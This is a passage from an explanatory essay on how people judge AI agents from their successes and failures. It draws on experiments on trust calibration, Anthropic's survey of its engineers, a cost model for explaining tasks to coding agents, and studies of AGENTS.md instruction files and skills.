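A failure can justify dropping an agent that has no earlier record. Suppose the treasurer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be a good one, which botches one job in ten, or a poor one, which botches half. If the first job goes wrong, the odds are five to one that the agent is poor, and dropping it would be reasonable if the treasurer has a better alternative. If the failure comes after nine similar jobs that went well, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the agent is good, and dropping it would be a mistake. This calculation assumes that every job is equally hard, but real jobs vary in difficulty.

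It also assumes that the agent was at fault. Nothing the participants did could have improved the statistical model, so those who thought it couldn't learn from its mistakes were right. An agent, however, may do better after one more sentence of explanation. Trying again is worthwhile if the treasurer can write that sentence in a minute, but perhaps not if working out what is missing would take an afternoon.

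## What people infer from a few AI successes and failures

A treasurer who has watched an agent do nine similar jobs can infer a fair amount about how it will do the tenth, but much less about how it will do a different kind of job. An agent that adds up a year of payments correctly may not set out the accounts as the auditor likes. People can learn a lot about a new colleague from a few observations because someone who can do the harder of two jobs can usually do the easier one, but this is often not true of AI systems.

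### Uneven ability

Researchers call AI ability "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while software agents' test scores are rising rapidly.

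Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares the range of possible tasks to a river, and the tasks a model can do correctly to the pylons of a bridge. Between pylons, the model has to guess from the nearest ones, and longer spans mean worse guesses. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The bridge is too risky for a person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres, although the 5-metre average makes it look safe. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safe enough for that person, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans.

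In the full model, a task is a point x on a line, and a and b are the nearest tasks on either side that the AI can do correctly. The expected squared error is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The expected squared error, σ²(x), is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them. Using the AI is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, and doing without it is worth 0. The number q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. If the pylons stand at random, with an average gap of g, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2g, and its average squared error is g/3. Someone who can't see the gaps should therefore use the AI only if g is less than 3q. Someone who can see them should use it for tasks near the pylons, even if its average error is high.

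The treasurer has to find the AI's gaps job by job. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks can differ in many ways, because each result is informative mainly about similar tasks. But the model may exaggerate how often people run into gaps, because it assumes their tasks are spread evenly across all possible tasks. Developers presumably train their systems most heavily on what people often ask for, so a set of accounts is probably closer to what the system was trained on than a task picked at random.

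### Judging an AI by what people find hard

One shortcut is to assume that whatever people find hard is also hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*, and they test whether people do it even when it doesn't work.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so a question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it. That version is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux present the result as an example of a mismatch, not as a guide to later systems.

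Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's results, with a small bonus for accuracy. They gave it about a 90% chance of getting the easiest questions right, which was too high, and 65% for the hardest, which was too low. A separate group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people only partly projected human difficulty onto it. It may also be gentler because they thought ChatGPT was better at maths than people are, since the tenth of the second group who were most optimistic about people produced nearly the same slope.

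Dreyfuss and Raux explain the pattern with a model like those used to mark school tests. Each person or AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Projection enters through a second equation:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

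Under this model, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good bookkeeper gets 2% of easy sums and 50% of hard sums wrong, while a poor one gets 20% and 80% wrong. Someone who initially thinks a bookkeeper is equally likely to be good or poor should put the odds of "poor" at ten to one after seeing a failure on an easy sum, but at only 1.6 to one after a failure on a hard sum. The 2023 ChatGPT failed easy and hard questions equally often, so the two kinds of failure should have counted the same.

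The researchers showed participants ChatGPT's result on one question, then asked again how they expected it to do on a different, hard question. Failing an easy question lowered expectations more than failing a hard one, and answering a hard question correctly raised them more than answering an easy one. Based on the slopes the researchers report, the difference between easy and hard questions was about 5 percentage points after a failure and 13 after a success, so in this experiment a success on a hard question misled people more than a failure on an easy one.

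Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about a system needs a starting point, and learning about every task separately could take much longer. The shortcut works badly when tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, or the reverse. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes another experiment in which people saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model.

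### After 60 delegations

To test whether more experience would correct the mistake, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants delegate 60 maths questions one at a time, each to a person or an AI, and showed them whether each choice had succeeded. Half the questions were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard, with people getting only 23% right. The AI got 66% right in both halves, so the best policy was to give the hard questions to the AI and the easy ones to people.

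For 59 participants, the researchers named the AI Morgan and displayed its sample answer as if someone were typing it. For another 58, they called it a black box and removed its humanlike features. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. Those in the Morgan group were more likely to give the AI every question (34% vs. 15%) and less likely to choose the best split (55% vs. 73%).

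Most participants settled on the best split, even with Morgan, so they were not projecting completely. Someone who projected completely would expect an AI that beats people on hard questions to beat them on easy ones too, and would never settle on that split. But about a third of the Morgan group had not learned it after 60 rounds of immediate, unambiguous feedback, which few real jobs provide. Participants who thought Morgan was good at one kind of question also tended to think it was good at the other. By the end, those two beliefs were unrelated among people who had used the black box.

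Results were more mixed in an earlier sample of 309 people. The black box again made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants hadn't realised which questions people find hard, since they didn't have to solve any. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school".

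### A chatbot that misunderstood parents

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Staff had checked its answers in advance, and the software matched each new question to the closest one on file. When the match was wrong, the user got good advice on a different question. For example, a parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are equally useless to the parent, but the first is a much more understandable mistake.

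Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failed exchanges with a chatbot that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful exchanges and then two failures. One group saw the more reasonable failures and the other saw the less reasonable ones. Both groups lost trust, but the drop was 75% larger in the group that saw the less reasonable failures. That group's estimate of how often the chatbot answers correctly also fell 80% more than the other group's.

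At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked it a question. Both measures were higher in the first group, but the later use is much weaker evidence than the choice of links because only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second asked anything.

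Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange failures misled people, because Dewey's answers were mostly very useful. But a user also has to decide what to do next. Someone who is told where to put a car seat can see that the answer relates to part of their question and can reword the rest, but the baby food answer doesn't show them what to reword. People might reasonably avoid a system whose failures don't show them what to explain better, even if those failures are rare. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strange failures also lowered people's estimates of how often Dewey was right.

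### Bidding to use an AI tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on an AI tool by how much people bid to use it. They did not find that mistakes on easy tasks reduced reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then looked at eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from instructions they wrote themselves. A correct diagram earned 50 cents.

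After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least that high, the participant paid the drawn price and used the tool. Otherwise they paid nothing and didn't use it. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who expects a 60% success rate should value it at 30 cents. If they bid 40 cents, they might have to pay 35, which is more than it's worth to them, and if they bid 20, they might miss the chance to use it for 25.

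Seeing more errors reduced reliance only slightly. Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of $0.20, but the mean bid fell by only $0.06. People may have already held opinions about AI that ten examples could only partly change. Success also depended on their own instructions, so a low bid could come from someone who trusted the tool but doubted their ability to explain the diagram to it.

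People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance. The true difference could still be a few cents, which would matter compared with the 6-cent difference in average bids between people who had seen one error and those who had seen five. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

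Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to hurt more than errors on hard ones, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. To explain why this didn't happen, they distinguish alignment (whether a tool succeeds where people expect it to) from clarity (how sure people are about where it succeeds). A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity and the errors were grouped at one end, so the pattern should have been about equally clear in both groups. By contrast, participants in the first maths experiment saw only one result before revising their predictions, and had to guess the rest from their own idea of what is difficult.

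The bidding method may also have played a part. On a questionnaire, people who had seen easy errors lowered their expectations of AI more than those who had seen hard ones, so the errors may have changed an attitude, in Lee and See's terms, without changing what people did. Averaging the bids over eight diagrams could also hide a sensible response, because someone who has watched the tool fail at simple diagrams and succeed at complex ones should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones.

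### Belief and delegation over 30 rounds

Both teams mostly measured what people thought or did after a batch of results. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people one result at a time. Each person worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, with the three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

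In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw its answer and the correct one, and said how likely it was to be right next time. The researchers compared these reports with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures:

expected accuracy = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy a person expects at the start, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers seen. S measures how firmly the person holds that initial expectation, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier results. Someone with p = 70% and S = 10 should expect about 64% accuracy after one wrong answer. To estimate S, the researchers asked people in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

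On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula implied. The person in the example would drop by about 3 points instead of 6. Since S came from people's own answers wherever possible, they reacted less to real results than they had said they would.

That average combines two very different kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the reports hadn't changed from the round before. Among those that had, the change was about 95% as large as the formula implied. Counting only the reports that changed leaves out many of the weakest reactions, so the 95% figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention.

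People's opinions can also shift without changing what they report. Under the formula, the person in the example, if still at 70% by the tenth round, should move by 1.5 points after a correct answer or 3.5 after a wrong one. Many people who round to the nearest 5 or 10 would leave the slider alone. But rounding doesn't explain well why some people's reports never moved in any of the 30 rounds. On average, these people began each task about 30 percentage points away from the assistant's actual accuracy and were no closer at the end. The others also began about 30 points away and got to within 21. So even most of the people who responded to the results still had a rather inaccurate opinion after ten of them.

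Opinions also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for what people believed. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

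Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that does well at one task often does well at others, so someone who knows nothing about how well it plans travel can learn a little from how well it handles grammar. The researchers had set the three accuracies in the experiment separately, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

Belief then shaped delegation, and so did self-confidence. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, Biswas and colleagues estimate:

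log-odds of delegating = 1.92 × belief in the AI − 1.54 × self-confidence + terms for the task, the round and the task order

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of delegating divided by the chance of not delegating. For someone who would delegate half the time, 20 more points of belief in the AI raise the chance of delegating to about 59%, while 20 more points of self-confidence lower it to about 42%. The plant operators weighed the two in much the same way. Belief in the AI mattered most for grammar and least for the picture questions, where people already delegated often.

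On average, one bad result seems to do little harm. A wrong answer on grammar lowers belief by perhaps 3 points. If nothing later offsets it, about 1 point carries over to travel planning, and the chance of delegating there falls by about half a percentage point. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, or with people who try an agent once and give up. One reason for the difference is that the average combines many people who didn't react with some who reacted strongly. The experiment also made it easy to keep learning. Participants couldn't permanently abandon the assistant without leaving the study, they didn't have to explain anything to it, and, unlike the plant operators, they saw what it would have done even when they chose to do the job themselves.

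### When the errors come first

The formula that Biswas and colleagues used depends only on the numbers of correct and wrong answers, so ten correct answers followed by ten wrong ones should leave a person with the same opinion as ten wrong answers followed by ten correct ones. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether the order affects people's opinions in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*.

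The participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name supposedly given by an AI system. An entomologist on the research team had actually written the names and made 21 of them wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. Some had studied entomology at university for at least a year, while the others knew little or nothing about it. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures, and the analysis covers 111 participants.

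Among people who knew entomology, those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly during the long run of correct names that followed. Of the 27 people in this second group, eight said their trust had gone up a little and 11 said they didn't trust the system. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". The order also affected how accurate both groups thought the system had been overall, although everyone had seen the same 40 names.

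The people who kept their distrust may not have been wrong. A system that misnames more than half the animals doesn't deserve much trust from someone who can name them unaided. They would have had reason to change their minds if they thought the system had improved, but nobody had told them whether it could. Comparing average trust over the whole session also exaggerates the lasting effect, since people who saw the correct names first spent the first half watching a system that seemed to make no mistakes. The difference between the two orders on a trust questionnaire at the end fell just short of statistical significance.

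In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, people also changed their reported beliefs most often at the start, after about 37% of the first three rounds and roughly 30% of the later ones. Under their formula, the first few results should change an opinion more than later ones because there is less experience to weigh against them, so this pattern alone is not evidence of a lasting first impression.

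The order made no significant difference for the novices in Nourani and colleagues' study. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong. So an experienced choir treasurer could give up on an agent whose first set of accounts is bad, while a newly elected one might present the same accounts to the members without noticing the errors. The researchers suggest showing new users examples of both correct and incorrect output before they start, so that their first impression depends less on luck, but they did not test this.

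## Anthropic's engineers and the cost of explaining a task

Few people in these experiments had to explain a job to the system, and those who did only had to describe a diagram. An engineer who hands work to a coding agent may have to explain how a large program fits together and which of its odd-looking parts are intentional. In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how they used Claude at work, and interviewed 53 of them. They mostly used Claude Code, an agent that can read and edit files and run commands.

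Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. When it collected the data, its most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages describe one summer, but the engineers' reasons for keeping or delegating a task may be less out of date.

### Frequent use, little full delegation

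On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which produced these figures, didn't define the phrase. Some people may have counted only tasks that need no checking, and others any task that needs just a quick look. The lowest available answer was 0–20%, so it covers people who could hand over nothing as well as those who could hand over a fifth of their work.

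The engineers said they usually worked with Claude step by step and checked what it produced, especially when the work was complex or mistakes would matter. An engineer might therefore not count a task as fully delegated even if Claude did most of it.

In the interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks whose results were easy to check, self-contained parts of a project, code they would soon throw away, and boring work. On average, people said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Engineers kept high-level design and decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, though many expected to hand over more of this as models improved.

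Anthropic's engineers disagreed about whether to give Claude unfamiliar work. Some gave it simple jobs in areas they knew little about, where it saved them a lot of effort. Others preferred to use it for work they could check. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought it took experience to see the problem. The second group wanted to avoid the position of the novices in Nourani and colleagues' study, who couldn't tell which insects the system had misnamed.

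These opinions come from employees of the company that sells Claude, which asked for their names in the first question of the survey. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, and that people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong, as the research group METR found when it timed experienced developers.

### Learning to rely on Google Maps

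Many of the engineers began with simple tasks and gradually handed over harder ones. One compared this to learning to rely on Google Maps. At first, this engineer used it only for routes they didn't know, much as they asked Claude to write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they did. Then they used it for routes they knew except for the last mile. Now they use it even for their daily commute, and if it suggests a different way, they take it and "just trust that it considered all options".

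The first stage fits the rule from the plant experiments that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. It also means people start with the tasks whose results they are least able to judge. That matters little with a map, because the driver either arrives or doesn't, but a faulty database query can return a plausible wrong number. On a familiar route, the driver can compare the suggestion with the route they would have taken, which is better evidence of how good the suggestions are. By the last stage, this engineer seems to have largely stopped comparing the AI's work with their own.

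Google Maps also needs only a destination, so its users have much less to learn about how to ask than Claude Code's users do.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of its staff's work with Claude Code from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2 on average. People stepped in with a message 4.1 times per record, down from 6.2, even though the tasks became somewhat harder. Growing trust could explain the change, but the models had also improved, and the records can't show how much each contributed.

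### The cold start problem

One engineer said "the cold start problem is probably the biggest blocker right now", referring to the effort of giving Claude context before it starts a task. The engineer knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude would not know by default. They could have spent time perfecting a prompt, but said they were "just going to go and do it" themselves. Anthropic does not report how many others felt the same way.

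The problem is worst for experts, because someone who has worked on a program for years has the most to explain about it and can also do the job fastest without help. Another engineer noticed that it was often quicker to do familiar work by hand, and a third would probably not use Claude for anything they expected to take less than ten minutes.

A simple formula captures this reasoning:

expected time when delegating = c + v + (1 − p)h

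Here c is the time spent giving context, v is the time spent checking the result, p is the chance that the result is good enough to use, and h is the time the task takes by hand. The agent fails with probability 1 − p, and the person then spends another h minutes doing the whole task by hand.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and its result takes ten minutes to check. A two-minute request gives the agent a 40% chance of success, and a 15-minute explanation gives it an 80% chance. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

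| What the person does | c | v | p | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a short request | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 48 |
| Explains fully | 15 | 10 | 0.8 | 37 |
| Explains fully, as a doubter expects it to go | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 55 |
| Explains once for five tasks, as a doubter expects it to go | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 43 |
| Explains once for five tasks | 3 | 10 | 0.8 | 25 |

Either way of delegating is faster than doing the task by hand, which takes an hour, and the full explanation saves 11 minutes more than the short request. But the person has to choose before seeing the result, so the choice depends on what they expect. Someone who thinks a full explanation would raise the chance of success only to 50% expects that approach to take 55 minutes, so they write the short request.

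A small difference in trust can change whether someone explains a task fully. A full explanation takes 13 extra minutes, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 13/60, or about 22 percentage points. Someone who expects a full explanation to succeed 60% of the time should therefore write the short request, and will see the agent succeed on 40% of tasks. Someone who expects 65% should explain, and will see it succeed on 80%. Like the plant operators who stayed on manual control, the person who writes short requests sees nothing that would correct their belief.

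Reusing an explanation changes the result. If the same 15 minutes of context serves five similar tasks, it adds three minutes to each, and even the doubter expects to spend only 43 minutes per task. Two tasks are enough to bring the time just under 48 minutes, since 7.5 + 10 + 30 = 47.5. A doubter who explains for this reason also sees how well delegating works, though five tasks are weak evidence. Four successes and one failure would favour an 80% success rate over a 50% one by only about 2.6 to one.

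The formula also supports the engineer's choice not to delegate ten-minute tasks. Delegating saves time only if c + v is less than p × h, so even a perfect agent saves time on such a task only if explaining and checking together take less than ten minutes. Suppose the result takes two minutes to check. The expected time is then 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 minutes with the short request, the same as doing the task by hand, and 15 + 2 + 2 = 19 minutes with the full explanation. If the agent already has the full explanation from earlier work, the expected time is only 4 minutes.

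### Some measured values

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same formula. It is a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, made up of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal work and revenue forecasts. The tasks in the part analysed took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt took 109. In 39% of comparisons, expert graders preferred the work of GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to a human expert's. If an expert tries GPT-5 first and redoes the tasks where its work falls short, the work goes 1.12 times as fast, saving about 44 minutes per task. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been quicker without AI.

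Their version has no c because the researchers had already written out the full context. Any time spent explaining would have to come out of those 44 minutes. They also tested prompts cut to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with these prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This supports the assumption that p rises with c, at least for that model.

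### When failures are not complete

Assuming that a person must redo the whole job when the AI fails is often too pessimistic. When other experts reviewed the work that had lost for GPT-5, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the human's. Fixing such work may take much less than h. But some of Anthropic's staff said that certain tasks took them significantly longer with Claude, because they had to clean up its code or make sense of something they hadn't written. Dealing with a failure can therefore also take more than h.

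People can also ask the agent to try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, trying until one worked would take c + v/p minutes on average. That is 27 minutes with the short request and 27.5 with the full explanation, so the advantage of explaining would disappear. But if an attempt failed because the request left out a fact, the next attempt will lack the same fact, so retrying will help much less.

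The formula doesn't cover work that nobody would otherwise have done, which staff estimated was 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Delegating such work can't save h minutes, because no one would have spent them. The formula also omits the time spent waiting for the agent, which the person may be able to use for something else.

A more serious omission is that checking misses some mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a fuller model to show why this matters. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost two minutes bandaging his throat. In one of Lijo's examples, a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Someone who thinks the AI makes mistakes a tenth as often as it does will check less. They appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but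 lose 33.5 once the consequences are counted.

In the same example, someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes by checking too much. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust too little than too much. That is good advice about checking, but the doubter in the table loses 11 minutes per task by explaining too little. A person can trust an agent enough to explain a task properly and still check the result, although someone who simply feels that the agent is unreliable may do neither.

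### Writing the explanation down

Programmers can easily reuse an explanation by putting it in a text file that coding agents read when they start work. The file goes in the project's repository, a shared folder that holds the code and a record of every change. It is commonly named AGENTS.md, which works with many agents, or CLAUDE.md, which is for Claude Code. An engineer can still interrupt the agent to supply missing context, but the file gives it the facts that apply across tasks in advance.

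*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories. A typical file had 485 words for Claude Code and about 335 for OpenAI's agent Codex. Of the 332 files the researchers read closely, 76% explained how to run or write tests, 71% gave details such as the preferred coding style, and 68% described the structure of the program. Only about 15% covered security.

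Developers often return to the file after writing it. Depending on the agent, they had changed between 59% and 67% of the files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The changes to a file often came a day or a few days apart, and they added much more than they removed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues take the gaps to mean that developers were adding instructions as new needs came up, rather than repeatedly rewording a prompt that had just failed. But Islam (2026) found in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* that 40% of 3,387 files had only one recorded modification, so many developers do seem to write the file and leave it.

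In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) counted how common the files had become by October 2026. Of 22,854 popular and active repositories, 26.3% had one or both, as did almost 60% of the 89 most popular. A typical set of instructions had grown to 818 words, although the increase may be due to which projects were chosen. Developers had edited four in five sets after creating them. About three quarters of the instructions came without a reason, which might make it harder for an agent or a new colleague to tell when an exception is sensible.

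It is often unclear who wrote these files. Many agents have a command that makes them read the repository and draft the file, so the human spends almost no time writing. Zarzycki found traces of such commands in 15.8% of the sets. A third showed some sign of reuse or AI help when the count also included text inserted by other tools, passages shared between projects, and files that first appeared in a commit marked as AI-assisted. The true share could be higher, because many tools leave no trace. A trace also doesn't mean that an AI wrote the whole file, since people edit drafts.

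### Does the file help the agent?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files make agents more successful. They gave four combinations of agent and model real tasks from Python repositories, mostly fixing errors and adding features. An attempt succeeded if the code passed every test. The agents tried 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no instruction files, both without a file and with one written by an AI. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects, where the researchers could also test the developers' own files.

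Compared with having no file, files written by AI lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these differences could easily be due to chance, but chance doesn't readily explain the developers' files doing better than the AI-written ones. The files also made the agents work longer. AI-written files raised the average cost of running the agent by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

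With the developers' files, Claude Code's average cost per task rose by 15 cents, from $1.15 to $1.30, which is little compared with the cost of a person's time. If the 2.4% improvement is real and means that 2.4 more tasks in every hundred succeed, the file saves an average of 1.4 minutes on tasks that take an hour by hand. An engineer who spent two hours writing and maintaining the file would need more than 80 such tasks to save that much time. However, Claude Code was the only agent whose success rate did not improve with the developers' files.

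The instructions did affect the agents' behavior. When a file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. The repository overview that most of the instruction files contained didn't help agents reach the files they needed to change any faster, presumably because they could find their way around the code without it.

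Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result on speed. They ran Codex on 124 small tasks from ten repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They only checked a sample of the results to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code. For the person who delegates, the shorter wait is also minor next to the minutes spent explaining and checking.

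The files made Codex cheaper to run in one study and more expensive in the other, which is odd because the two studies used closely related models. Lulla and colleagues chose files that described both the project's structure and its conventions, and they chose tasks that changed no more than 100 lines of code. Perhaps a good description saves relatively more on a small task, but neither study tested this.

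In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) later repeated the comparison with newer models and 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its runs without the developers' file and 56% with it, while Codex's success rate fell from 59% to 57%. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, though even a 10-point improvement would save six minutes on an hour-long task.

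Khatri reports that in the attempts that came closest to passing, the agent had usually made a design or logic error that more facts about the project would not have prevented. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login before it expired, but its code waited for the login to fail and then tried again. The formula treats c as a way to raise p, but context can't raise p much when the agent lacks skill or already has the facts it needs.

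### Context the agent can't find for itself

The tests may also have made instruction files look less useful than they are. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite the description of each task in their new set with precise specifications, because many of the originals were too vague. Lulla and colleagues did something similar. Real users often leave such details out. Because these agents already had a good explanation of the task, the file could add only general background about the project, much of which they could get by reading the code. The results therefore don't show that explaining a task is a waste of time.

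Many instructions concern things that automatic tests don't cover, such as how to describe a change to colleagues or which coding style to use. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at two projects that had added a rule about indenting code with four spaces. The share of lines in AI-written code that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% in one project and from 20% to 8% in the other. Two projects are too few to establish that the rule caused the drop. But an engineer who would otherwise have to correct the indentation saves time even if p, as measured by the tests, stays the same.

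One of the files in Khatri's study contained a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took about ten minutes less. This was a chance finding from only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file. The warning is still a good example of knowledge that solves a cold start problem, because an agent could otherwise learn how long the tests take only by starting them and waiting.

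Reusable instructions have had much larger effects when they describe how to do a particular kind of task. Developers call a folder of such instructions and scripts, which an agent opens when it needs them, a skill. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of tests of skills, those that people had selected and edited raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points in three combinations of agent and model. When the same agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills.

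Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked the benchmark's code and reanalysed 8,769 attempts. They found faults in how some tasks were set up or marked. Excluding those tasks reduced the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points, which is still substantial. On an hour-long task, a gain of 15.3 points would save about nine minutes, so a skill that took 90 minutes to write would recover that time after ten uses. Most people will probably gain less, because a benchmark for skills contains tasks for which a relevant skill exists.

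In both lines of research, instructions written by people worked better than those an agent wrote for itself, probably because an agent can include only information it already has or can find. A command that generates the file therefore saves the effort of explaining but supplies little of what the engineer with the cold start problem had in mind.

Written context can also go out of date, and developers add to these files more readily than they delete from them. If the choir treasurer kept such a file for the accounts, the auditor's preferred layout might stay useful for years. The note that the March payment for the hall covers two years would be just as useful at first, but after that it could cause a mistake the agent would not have made without the file.

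## Developers who misjudged how much AI helped them

Whether a written explanation is worth the effort depends on how much time the agent saves, which Anthropic's engineers could only estimate. In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of another group of programmers. The speed result is now out of date, but the programmers also badly misjudged how much AI was helping them, and it isn't clear that better models would fix that.

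### Timing the work

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

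The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. AI was allowed for 136 of them and not for the other 110. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

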